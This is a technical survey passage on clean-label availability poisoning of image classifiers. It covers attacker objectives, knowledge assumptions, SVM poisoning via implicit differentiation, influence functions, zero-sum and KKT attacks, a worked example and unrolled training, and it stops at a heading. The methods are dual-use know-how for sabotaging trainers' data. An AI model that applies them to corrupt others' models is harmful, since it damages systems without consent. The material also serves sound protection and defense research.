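# Threat models for clean-label availability poisoning: the attacker's two-level objective, its approximations and what attackers assume about the trainer

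## The attacker's objective, powers and knowledge

In clean-label availability poisoning, an attacker makes small changes to training inputs, usually images, but leaves their labels alone, so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary inputs. A poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labeled "dog". A photographer or a social network can also use the technique for protection, perturbing pictures before publishing them so that a company that scrapes them gains little by training on them. Researchers call pictures perturbed for this purpose unlearnable examples.

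Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier f takes an image x and returns a probability for each possible label. Its parameters θ (millions of numbers, in a neural network) determine those probabilities. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ scores the output against the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts θ to lower the training loss, which is the sum of these scores over the collected examples. The goal is a low test loss, the average score on new images from the same source. Normally, a model with a low training loss also has a fairly low test loss. An availability attack poisons the training images so that the model fits them but fails on clean ones.

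The attacker perturbs the data, and the trainer then trains a model on it. Papers name these parties differently, and "defender" can mean either one. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the person who perturbs the images, while *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) uses it for the person who trains the model. Trainers are exposed because they gather so much data from places they do not control. Lu and colleagues describe how an attacker can send corrupted samples straight to whoever is collecting them, for instance through a chatbot or a spam filter, or put them on the web and wait for a scraper.

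Other kinds of poisoning have narrower aims. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test example. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger pattern, so the attacker must also be able to plant the trigger at test time. An availability attack needs no trigger and lowers accuracy on test inputs in general. Availability attacks are also called indiscriminate or untargeted attacks, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists several more names, including delusive attacks, generalization attacks and perturbative availability poisons.

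### The objective for a fully perturbed training set

Suppose the attacker can change every image in the training set. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write the attacker's problem in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta^*(\delta)),y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i),\qquad \|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i.$$

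Here δ is the set of perturbations δ₁ to δₙ, one for each training image, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean images and their labels. The attacker chooses small changes to the training images so that a model trained to fit the changed images as closely as possible will do as badly as possible on clean images.

This is a bi-level objective, an optimisation problem that has another optimisation problem as its constraint. The trainer solves the inner problem by minimising training loss, and the attacker wants to solve the outer problem by maximising test loss. Because the perturbations affect test loss only through the trained parameters θ*(δ), which depend on the entire training run, Fowl and colleagues call a direct solution intractable for neural networks. Published attacks instead solve a relaxation, which is an easier problem.

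The constraint uses the sign ∈ because a neural network has many parameter settings that fit its training data about equally well. The random starting point and the order of the examples help determine which one the trainer gets, so the attacker needs perturbations that work for more or less any of them.

Lu and colleagues treat the attacker as the leader in a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best response. The order matters in practice. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their attack lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 percentage points when the attacker led and by 0.47 points when the roles were reversed.

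The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may change an image. Most papers apply it in the ℓ∞ norm, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. The common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Huang and colleagues justify this figure by citing earlier research that found changes of this size imperceptible to people. However, the budget only approximates invisibility. Fowl and colleagues use 8/255 as their standard but reserve the phrase "almost imperceptible" for 4/255, and they suggest a smaller ε for anyone who wants images closer to the originals.

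An attacker may also restrict δ further by using the same perturbation for every image in a class. This class-wise noise is easier to make than sample-wise noise, which gives each image its own perturbation as in the formula above, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is also easier to expose.

### Poisoned points added to a clean set

Many attackers cannot touch the trainer's existing data and can only add to it. Let C be the clean set, P the set of poisoned points and V a set of clean validation examples on which the attacker estimates the test loss. The problem that Lu and colleagues study is then

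$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in V}\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta^*(P)),y)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(P)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),y)+\sum_{(x',y')\in P}\mathcal{L}(f(x';\theta),y')\Big].$$

The outer problem is the same as before, except that it uses V for the unknown distribution. The inner problem now includes a term that the attacker cannot influence. Every parameter setting that does badly on clean images also does badly on C, so its training loss is high and the trainer's optimiser moves away from it. A fully perturbed training set has no clean images to produce this effect.

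The extra term also determines which relaxations make sense. In one relaxation, the attacker maximises the training loss itself, so that both sides optimise the same quantity. This can fail when the attacker adds points, because a few badly fitted points can raise the total loss while the model still classifies clean images correctly. When Lu and colleagues tried it on MNIST, the accuracy of the convolutional network rose from 99.13% to 99.55%. They consider the same relaxation workable for a fully perturbed set, where no untouched images remain for the model to fit.

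In an intermediate case, probably the most common one for published photographs, the attacker perturbs a set of images and the trainer mixes in clean images from elsewhere. Yu and Sakuma (2025) call this partial availability in *Beyond Full Poisoning*. The inner problem has the two-part form, and the perturbations obey the same bound as in the formula for the full set.

Papers that mix clean and poisoned data report the amount of poison in two ways. Some divide the number of poisoned points by the number of clean ones; call that r. Others divide by the size of the final training set, which gives the poison ratio ρ. The conversion is

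$$\rho=\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Lu and colleagues set r to 3% in their main experiments. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, they keep 35,000 clean images for training, so the attacker adds 1,050, which make up 2.91% of the final 36,050. Conversely, a ρ of 3% corresponds to an r of 3.09%. The choice of denominator hardly matters at this level, but it matters a good deal at higher ones. An r of 100% means that only half of the final set is poisoned, and a ρ of 80% means four poisoned images for every clean one. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues switch to the final set as the denominator when they compare their attack with unlearnable examples. They also write ε for the poison fraction, whereas most papers on unlearnable examples, and the formulas here, use ε for the size of a perturbation.

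### What the attacker knows

Lu and colleagues sort availability attacks by what the attacker has access to:

- Perfect knowledge: the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure.
- Training-only: the training data, the model and the training procedure, without the test data.
- Training-data-only: the training data and nothing else.

An attacker with perfect knowledge can evaluate both levels of the objective. A training-only attacker can simulate the inner problem but has to estimate the outer one, which Lu and colleagues do by holding back 30% of the original training data as V. A training-data-only attacker, who has the least knowledge, does not know the inner problem itself. Lu and colleagues study the training-only attacker on the grounds that test data are often proprietary and that existing training-data-only attacks, such as flipping labels at random, do little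 to deep networks.

Other authors classify attacks as white-, grey- or black-box, but they use these terms differently. In *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, Qiu (2022) defines a white-box attacker as one who has both the training algorithm, including the model's parameters, and the labelled samples. A grey-box attacker has one of the two, and a black-box attacker has neither. Fowl and colleagues call their setting "completely black-box" because the attacker does not know the trainer's architecture, initialisation, optimiser or learning-rate schedule. But in their main experiments the attacker holds and perturbs all of the training data, which would make the attack grey-box under Qiu's definition.

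At all three levels in the scheme of Lu and colleagues, the attacker has the trainer's training data. Someone who perturbs a few hundred holiday photographs does not have that data, and has to guess at the test distribution, the trainer's other data, the architecture and the training procedure.

The attacker usually assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so it can estimate test loss on images held back from its own collection. In doing so, it also assumes that the trainer wants the classifier the attacker has in mind. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) object in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* that the purpose of the training is unknown, so a protective perturbation should work for several tasks at once.

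The clean term in the inner problem represents the trainer's other data. Yu and Sakuma let the attacker use a proxy for these data, either extra samples from the same distribution or a portion of its own images that it leaves unperturbed. Huang and colleagues state that the person perturbing the images cannot see the full training set. But for sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, they generate the perturbations from the entire training set, and in the main comparisons they perturb all of it. Their main results therefore come from a stronger attacker than the one in their problem statement, although they also test smaller shares of perturbed data.

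Where the architecture is unknown, the attacker trains a surrogate model and hopes that perturbations made against it will transfer. In tests by Lu and colleagues on MNIST with r at 3%, poison made against logistic regression, a linear classifier, took 2.79 percentage points off the accuracy of logistic regression but only 0.12 off that of a three-layer neural network. Poison made against a convolutional network reduced the accuracy of all three models, by 3.22 points for logistic regression, 1.47 for the three-layer network and 1.11 for the convolutional network itself. Poison can therefore still work when the attacker guesses the architecture wrong, if the surrogate is a good one, though three small models on one easy dataset are weak evidence. Drawing on work by Demontis and colleagues, the American standards institute NIST (2025) lists the target model's inherent vulnerability and the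 surrogate's complexity as two factors behind transfer, both in poisoning and in attacks at test time.

The training procedure covers everything else about the run, including the optimiser, the image augmentation and when the trainer stops. Even the choice of when to stop can undo an attack. Huang and colleagues found that purely random class-wise noise prevents a network from learning CIFAR-10, but chiefly after about the fifteenth pass through the data, so a trainer who stops early escapes it. Adversarial training is a larger deviation, in which the trainer perturbs the inputs at each step to raise the model's loss and trains the model on the result. According to *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), this defeats Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise, which works by lowering the training loss, because adversarial changes to the protected images can still raise the loss sharply and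 leave the model something to learn.

### Two meanings of "clean-label"

In its looser sense, "clean-label" means that the attacker modifies the input but not the label. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, as another name for attacks on inputs. Qiu uses a stricter sense, which also requires the perturbation of the image to be invisible to human experts, so that the label still looks right when one of them checks it.

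In the looser sense, an attack with no limit on δ still counts as clean-label if it turns the dog into a cat and keeps the label "dog". Any reviewer would see that the resulting image is a mislabelled cat. A bound on each δᵢ rules this out, and the bi-level objective for the fully perturbed set includes such a bound.

Lu and colleagues call their attack clean-label in two senses, first because it leaves the labels unchanged and later because the poisoned images resemble clean ones. They set no explicit bound on the perturbation. The resemblance comes from first training the network that generates the poison to reproduce its inputs, and it does not always hold. The digits they produced against neural networks look much like the originals, but those produced against logistic regression are visibly different. Lu and colleagues also compare their attack with the error-minimising noise of Huang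 and colleagues on a fully perturbed CIFAR-10. The poisoned models reach 16.65% accuracy under their attack and 19.93% under the noise. Only the noise had to stay within a perturbation budget, so the comparison does not show which method does more damage for a given amount of visible change.

Yu and Sakuma go further and include the bound in their definitions. They use "indiscriminate poisoning" for attacks that may add new samples or change existing ones without restriction, and "availability attack" only for imperceptible changes to a fixed number of samples. Most authors treat the two terms as synonyms.

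### Data owners and saboteurs

Sabotage and data protection share the same outer problem. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by intent, malicious harm or protection, and warn that protective methods could also be used for malicious or anti-competitive ends. The two also differ in practice, starting with which data each party controls.

A saboteur who has not broken into the trainer's database can only add points, usually few compared with the existing data. For that reason Lu and colleagues regard added points as the more realistic threat and perturbation of the whole set as a model better suited to protection. A data owner has the images before the trainer does and can perturb them without a break-in. The owner may be a platform. Fowl and colleagues imagine a social media company that perturbs all of its users' pictures before displaying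 them, so that a rival who scrapes the site gets only perturbed pictures. The owner may also be a single user, whose photographs are a small fraction of a trainer's dataset. The objective that assumes a fully perturbed training set describes the platform reasonably well but the single user badly.

In Huang and colleagues' account, the owner also perturbs the images only once and cannot change them afterwards or interfere with training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, conclude that the trainer controls everything after release, including re-encoding, image restoration and countermeasures aimed at that very protection. A saboteur whose poison stops working can make new poison, but an owner cannot recall photographs that are already published. Zhang and colleagues add that the usual ranking of knowledge levels is reversed. Security research treats the white-box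 attacker as the informative worst case, but for an owner the black-box setting is the demanding test, since owners can rarely inspect the system they are up against. A training-only experiment is therefore a sensible way to study sabotage but too lenient a test of protection.

Saboteurs and data owners also define success differently. A saboteur wants the trainer's model to be worse than one trained on the clean data alone. For an owner, it can be enough that the poisoned data doesn't improve the model. Fowl and colleagues report that models trained on only the clean part of a dataset do just as well as models trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. That result protects the owner's images but doesn't achieve the saboteur's goal.

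*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) has an experiment that also meets the saboteur's standard. A model trained only on the clean half of the data reached 91.16% accuracy, and adding the unlearnable half lowered this by more than 21 percentage points, to 69.68%. Many papers on protection report only clean test accuracy, where lower means better protection. Showing that the perturbed images do harm, rather than merely add nothing, also requires the accuracy of a model trained without them.

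Sometimes an owner cares about only part of the test distribution. In the face-recognition experiment of Fowl and colleagues, the attacker perturbs the pictures of certain users and succeeds if the model fails to recognise those users, even if it recognises everyone else. A saboteur only needs the trainer's classifier to fail at its task, but by the standard that Ye and colleagues set, an owner needs the images to be of no help to a model on any task.

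## Poisoning a support vector machine by differentiating its exact solution

For some models, including the support vector machine (SVM), an attacker can calculate exactly how changing a training point will move the trained parameters. An SVM is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible. Its training problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima, and training on the same data with the same settings gives essentially the same classifier every time. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used this property in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* to optimise the two-level objective without a relaxation.

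The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and adds one point to the training set. To make this point, the attacker copies an image from one class, gives the copy the other class's label, and changes the pixels step by step to raise the loss on a validation set V. The wrong label stays fixed and the changes to the pixels can be large, so the attack is not clean-label in either sense of the term. It is still a precursor to clean-label attacks, because in both cases the attacker optimises only the inputs and has to predict how they will affect training.

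Biggio and colleagues considered the attack's need to control labels an important practical limitation. An attacker can send a spam filter any message, but the filter's users decide whether to mark it as spam. The poison would therefore have to mislead whoever assigns the labels, a problem Biggio and colleagues left to future work.

### The gradient through the trained parameters

Let F(θ, x) be the trainer's total loss when the poisoned point has input x, and let G(θ) be the loss on V. The trainer chooses θ*(x) to minimise F, and the attacker wants to make G(θ*(x)) as large as possible. Because x affects G only through θ*, the chain rule gives

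$$\frac{dG}{dx}=\nabla_\theta G(\theta^*)^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}.$$

The gradient of G is easy to compute, but dθ*/dx, which measures how the trained parameters change when the poison changes slightly, is difficult. An attacker could estimate it by slightly changing each pixel in turn and retraining, but that would take 784 training runs for one step on a 28 × 28 image.

Implicit differentiation avoids the retraining. At the minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero:

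$$\nabla_\theta F(\theta^*(x),x)=0.$$

This equation holds for every x, so its left-hand side stays at zero as x changes. Differentiating it with respect to x gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}+\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}=0,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{dx}=-H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the parameters, which measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. The mixed second derivative measures how much moving the poison changes the gradient of the training loss at the current parameters. The same change in gradient shifts the minimum further when the loss curves more gently.

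The formula requires a loss with second derivatives and a Hessian that has an inverse. An SVM's hinge loss fails the smoothness requirement. It is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary with room to spare and rises in a straight line otherwise, with a kink where the two parts meet. Biggio and colleagues get around the kink by working with the form of the SVM's solution. The classifier gives an image the score

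$$s(x)=\sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j,x)+b,$$

where each label y is +1 or −1, K measures the similarity of two images (their dot product, for a linear SVM), and the sign of the score decides the class. Training sets b and the weights α, which lie between zero and a cap chosen by the trainer. Training points well clear of the boundary on the correct side get a weight of zero. Points inside the gap or on the wrong side get the cap, and points exactly on the edge of the gap can get anything in between.

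A point on the edge satisfies y·s(x) = 1. When the attacker moves the poison slightly, the other weights and b must adjust so that every such equation still holds and the sum of all the α·y stays at zero. These equations are linear, with one unknown for each edge point and one for b, so a training set of a hundred images gives at most about a hundred unknowns. This is still implicit differentiation, but it starts from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the general conditions for a constrained optimum, instead of from a zero gradient.

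The derivative is valid only while no point changes group, for example by moving off the edge of the gap. Biggio and colleagues therefore take many tiny steps, updating the previous solution to the new exact SVM after each one. They can guarantee only a local maximum because the attacker's problem is not convex in x, even though the trainer's problem is convex in the parameters.

The equations also show why this attacker flips the label. The gradient is proportional to the poisoned point's own weight α, so the attack stalls if that weight falls to zero. A typical, correctly labelled image lies well clear of the boundary, so its weight is zero and small changes to it do not change the SVM. With the wrong label, the same image normally falls on the wrong side of the boundary, where its weight is at the cap. An attacker who had to keep the labels correct could get a gradient only from images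 on the edge of the gap or inside it.

### Results on handwritten digits

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on two overlapping clouds of artificial points in the plane, with 25 training points per class. In two dimensions they could place the poison point at every position on a grid, train an SVM each time and map the resulting error. The attack reached a good local maximum on this map for both a linear SVM and one with a curved boundary. In the linear case, the error kept growing as the poison point moved away from the data, so they had to confine the point to a box, where it ended up in a corner.

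They then used pairs of MNIST digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. For each pair, they trained a linear SVM on 100 random images, optimised the poison on 500 validation images and measured the error on MNIST's test images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The attack starts from a plain label flip, so the error at its first step is the error from the flip alone. Optimising the image raised the error much further. It also made the image look more like the digit it was falsely labelled as. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened like a 1, and the bottom of the 9 became rounder, like an 8.

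Adding more poisoned images, optimised one after another, raised the error further, although the results varied widely between random samples. The small training set also makes the attack look more effective, because one image is about 1% of a set of 101 and a boundary fitted to so few points is easy to move. Lu and colleagues later repeated the attack on the digits 1 and 7 with training sets of different sizes, keeping the number of poisoned points at 3% of the clean ones. They found that the attack weakened as the training set grew.

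Even for linear models, an attacker may not need the exact gradient. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) proposes a heuristic that avoids the two-level problem. The attacker picks a class, estimates where its images lie most densely, and places a point there with another class's label. A straight boundary cannot separate such a point from its neighbours. To save computation, the attacker builds each poisoned image as a weighted mixture of real ones, optimising 15 weights instead of 784 pixels on MNIST, and 30 instead of 3,072 on CIFAR-10. The attack needs neither the trainer's training set nor any retraining.

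Cinà and colleagues tested the heuristic on linear SVMs and logistic regression, using two pairs of classes from each dataset and poisoning up to 20% of the final training set. The heuristic did about as much damage as the attacks that solve the two-level problem, and sometimes more when the trainer regularised the model lightly. It was also much faster, cutting the time to make 100 poisoned images against an SVM on the digits 4 and 0 from 123 seconds to 11. Against logistic regression on CIFAR-10's frogs and ships, the time to make 75 images fell from 16,851 seconds to about 9.

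In their two-dimensional illustration, the heuristic puts its point in the middle of a class, far from the exact solution of the two-level problem, which lies at the edge of the data. An attacker can therefore do serious damage to a linear classifier without finding the best attack. However, the method depends on wrong labels, and deep networks tolerate those well. When Lu and colleagues added as many randomly mislabelled images to MNIST as there were clean ones, a three-layer network lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy and a convolutional network lost 0.07.

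### Influence functions and correct labels

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, obtained the same derivative using influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how the fitted parameters change when one data point gets slightly more weight. They used influence functions mainly to find the training examples behind a given prediction, but also worked out the effect of replacing an input x with x + δ, which for small δ gives the formula above. They note that the resulting attack is mathematically equivalent to the one on SVMs.

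Koh and Liang left the labels unchanged in their experiment. They trained only the last layer of Inception v3, a large pretrained image network, on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. The attacker changed the pixels so little that each picture still rounded to the same 8-bit values, and retrained the last layer after each step of the attack. Koh and Liang targeted each of the 591 test pictures that the clean model classified correctly in a separate attack. Changing one training picture flipped the prediction for 57% of them, changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one.

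Each of these attacks targets one test picture. Koh and Liang also ran a test slightly closer to an availability attack, in which they raised the average loss over 30 pictures of the same dog. Altering a single training picture flipped the predictions for 16 of them. The exact derivative applies here because training only the last layer amounts to logistic regression, which is convex. In practice, saving the pictures as ordinary 8-bit files would round the perturbations away.

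Koh and Liang also tried the general formula on a linear SVM. When they set the slope at the kink to zero, the formula greatly overestimated the influence of individual points. After they smoothed the kink slightly, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.95.

### Training loss in place of test loss

An attacker can also avoid the derivative by changing the objective. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, wanted to bound the damage that any attack could do to a trainer who first removes outliers. They assumed that test loss is close to the average training loss on the clean data, which is reasonable if the model does not overfit. Losses are never negative, so adding the poisoned points' loss can only increase the total. With C for the clean set, P for the poisoned points and n for the number of clean points, this gives

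$$\text{test loss}\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{C}\mathcal{L}\;\le\;\frac1n\Big[\sum_{C}\mathcal{L}+\sum_{P}\mathcal{L}\Big].$$

The trainer minimises the right-hand side. If the attacker maximises it, the two-level problem becomes

$$\max_P\,\min_\theta\ \frac1n\Big[\sum_{C}\mathcal{L}+\sum_{P}\mathcal{L}\Big].$$

This is a zero-sum game, because every gain for the attacker is an equal loss for the trainer. Steinhardt and colleagues solve it by repeatedly finding the allowed point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusting the model to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that point. The points they find form the attack. For a convex loss and a fixed rule for removing outliers, they prove that this attack comes close to the maximum when the dataset is large.

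The possible damage depended heavily on the data. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews sorted by sentiment, adding 3% poisoned data raised an SVM's test error from 12% to 23%. For the digits 1 and 7, none of the attacks tested pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data, and the approximate upper bound was 7%. In the digit tests, the trainer knew the true centre of each class and could discard points far from it. When the trainer had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poisoned data raised the error to 40%.

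An upper bound on the test loss is useful to a trainer, because a low bound guarantees a low loss. It is less useful to an attacker, because adding points that the model fits badly can raise the bound without changing the test loss. Steinhardt and colleagues note that the bound is fairly tight only if the model ends up fitting the poisoned data well.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang address this weakness in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They first choose a set of bad parameters, called decoy parameters, then look for poisoned points that lead the trainer to them. The gradients of the clean and poisoned losses must cancel at the decoy parameters, so the attacker searches for points that bring their sum close to zero. This "KKT attack" never differentiates through training. An improved version of the zero-sum attack also requires the poisoned points to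 have a low loss at the decoy parameters, which rules out points that no useful bad model would fit.

Both methods need a good decoy, usually a model trained on flipped labels. Flipped labels barely harm neural networks, so Lu and colleagues could not obtain useful decoys for these networks. In their MNIST tests, with 3% as many poisoned points as clean ones, the improved zero-sum attack lowered accuracy by 2.79 percentage points for logistic regression, but by only 0.22 for a three-layer network and 0.06 for a convolutional one.

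### A worked example

A model with a single weight is small enough to compare these objectives by hand. It predicts w·x, the loss is squared error, and the training points (x, y) are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The test point is (1, 0.9). The attacker may move each training x by at most 0.5 and cannot change any y. For any inputs x₁ and x₂, the trainer's best weight is

$$w^*=\frac{x_1y_1+x_2y_2}{x_1^2+x_2^2}=\frac{x_1+2x_2}{x_1^2+x_2^2}.$$

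On the clean data w* is 5/5 = 1, and the test loss is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01.

**Maximising the test loss.** The weight w* is largest within the allowed range when the attacker moves both inputs down by 0.5, to 0.5 and 1.5. It is then 3.5/2.5 = 1.4, and the test loss is (1.4 − 0.9)² = 0.25. Moving both inputs up by 0.5 gives the smallest weight, about 0.76, and a test loss of 0.018. The attacker's true optimum is therefore the perturbation (−0.5, −0.5).

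**Using the derivative.** The Hessian of the summed training loss is 2(x₁² + x₂²) = 10. The mixed second derivative for input i is 2(2wxᵢ − yᵢ), or 2 for the first point and 4 for the second. The formula gives

$$\frac{dw^*}{dx_1}=-\frac{2}{10}=-0.2,\qquad \frac{dw^*}{dx_2}=-\frac{4}{10}=-0.4.$$

The test loss rises with w at a rate of 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, so its derivatives with respect to the two inputs are −0.04 and −0.08. Both are negative, so the attacker correctly moves both inputs down. However, a straight-line prediction underestimates the effect, giving w = 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.3 instead of 1.4, because the derivatives change along the way. If the attacker stops halfway, retrains and recalculates them, the prediction improves to about 1.37. Smaller steps with retraining, as in the SVM attack, reduce the error further.

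The target of 0.9 also matters because the clean model would fit a test point of (1, 1) perfectly. The gradient of the test loss would then be zero, giving the attacker no direction to move in.

**Maximising the minimised training loss** is the zero-sum objective. Its value is high for inputs that no straight line through the origin can fit, and its maximum is at (+0.5, −0.5), where both inputs equal 1.5 but the targets are still 1 and 2. The best training loss rises from 0 to 0.5, but the best weight is still 4.5/4.5 = 1, so the attack does no harm. The most harmful perturbation has a minimised training loss of only 0.1, so this objective ranks it lower.

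**Minimising the training loss over both δ and w.** Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise uses this objective. The clean data already have a training loss of zero, so making no change is optimal. The perturbation (−0.25, −0.5) is also optimal, because it moves the inputs to 0.75 and 1.5, which w = 4/3 fits perfectly. The same is true of every perturbation that keeps the second input at twice the first, including one that helps the trainer by giving w = 0.9 and a test loss of zero.

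Like Fowl and colleagues, the attacker can ignore retraining and maximise the training loss of an already trained model, here with w frozen at 1. This loss is δ₁² + δ₂², which is 0.5 at all four corners of the allowed square. Maximising it therefore doesn't distinguish the most harmful perturbation from the other three corners, one of which lowers the test loss to 0.003.

| Objective | Perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) | Weight after training | Test loss |
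|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise test loss after training | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| Maximise minimised training loss | (+0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Minimise training loss over δ and w | any (t, 2t) with t from −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.8 to 1.33 | 0 to 0.19 |
| Maximise training loss at w = 1 | any of the four corners | 0.76 to 1.4 | 0.003 to 0.25 |

The example proves that the objectives differ but does not show how they rank on deep networks. It has one weight and two points, its perturbations are large compared with the inputs, and its ties depend on a clean model that fits the data perfectly. A network with millions of parameters can learn patterns in the perturbation that a single weight cannot represent.

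### Why the exact route fails for deep networks

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. Koh and Liang's logistic regression on MNIST has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory. ResNet-18, which many poisoning papers attack, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has roughly 120 trillion entries and would take up about 480 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it in the standard way would take about 10²¹ operations, since the number of operations grows with the cube of the parameter count.

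Size alone doesn't rule the method out, because the attacker needs only the product of the inverse and one vector, the gradient of the validation loss. Koh and Liang approximate this product with repeated Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Lu and colleagues use a similar shortcut in their total-gradient attack on neural networks.

A harder problem is that a deep network's training loss has many minimisers, so the function θ*(x) that the attacker wants to differentiate does not exist. The same problem arises even in the worked example if a product of two weights, u·v, replaces w, because every pair with u·v = 1 then fits the clean data perfectly. The training loss is flat along this curve, so the Hessian has no inverse at any point on it. The ambiguity is harmless here because all these pairs make the same predictions, but two minimisers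 of a large network's loss can disagree on test images.

A common fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it invertible. Koh and Liang tested this on a convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 steps. They removed training points one at a time, continued training, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and it probably stayed near the same solution because they resumed training from the parameters it had already reached. A trainer who collects poisoned images and starts from new random weights may reach a very different solution. Lu and colleagues, citing later work by Basu, Pope and Feizi, consider influence functions inaccurate for neural networks.

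Training is random, so the attacker also needs poison that works across many runs, but the formula describes only the neighbourhood of one solution. The formula assumes that the gradient of the training loss is exactly zero, and trainers usually stop well before it gets there.

The derivative is accurate only for small movements, as the gap between 1.3 and 1.4 in the example shows. Biggio and colleagues could solve the SVM again after every step because updating the solution took a fraction of a second. For a deep network, each new solution requires another full training run. Attackers who still want a gradient through training can instead differentiate a limited number of actual training steps. This technique, called unrolling, does not require the trainer to reach a minimum.

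## Simulating the training run: unrolling, a noise generator and a kernel approximation

To unroll training, an attacker runs k steps of gradient descent on the poisoned data and treats the resulting parameters, θₖ, as one long formula in the perturbations δ. With a training loss F and a step size η, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta F(\theta_t,\delta).$$

The outer objective stays the same, except that θₖ takes the place of the exact minimiser θ*. Differentiating a step gives

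$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\delta}=(I-\eta H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\delta}-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta},$$

where the attacker evaluates the Hessian Hₜ and the mixed derivative at θₜ. The first term carries forward what the perturbations did to earlier steps, and the second adds their effect on the current one. Unlike implicit differentiation, this requires no inverse Hessian.

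In practice, the attacker works backwards from the last step because that requires tracking only one vector. But each backward step needs the parameters from that point in training, so plain unrolling stores all k sets. Memory and computation grow in proportion to k. One copy of ResNet-18's parameters takes 44 megabytes, and training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes in batches of 125 takes 80,000 steps. The stored parameters alone would fill 3.5 terabytes, and the attacker would have to repeat the whole run for every update of δ.

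### The bias of a short simulation

Attackers therefore truncate the simulation, which biases the gradient. Suppose the attacker starts from a trained model and the Hessian H stays constant nearby. After k steps the derivative is

$$\frac{d\theta_k}{d\delta}=-\eta\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(I-\eta H)^j\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta}.$$

If H has an inverse and η is small enough, η times the sum approaches H⁻¹ as k grows, which gives the exact derivative. Stopping after k steps leaves out a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the effect along a direction where the loss has curvature λ. Two steps miss a quarter of the effect when ηλ is 0.5, but 99.8% of it when ηλ is 0.001, and in that case it takes about 690 steps to capture half. A short simulation therefore captures mostly the effects along directions of high curvature.

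A short unroll that starts early in training can even reverse the gradient's sign. Take the one-weight model from the worked example, with training points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a test point of (1, 0.9). The best attack lowers both inputs, and the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to the first input is −0.04. Starting from a weight of zero with η = 0.05, the first three steps take the weight to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The derivative through those three steps is +0.00125, so the attacker would raise the inputs. This happens because the weight is still below the test target of 0.9 at that point, so holding it down increases the test loss. By the end of training the weight is above the target, and the attacker needs to push it up instead. Unrolling ten steps gives a derivative of −0.039, which is close to the exact value.

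### Running gradient descent backwards

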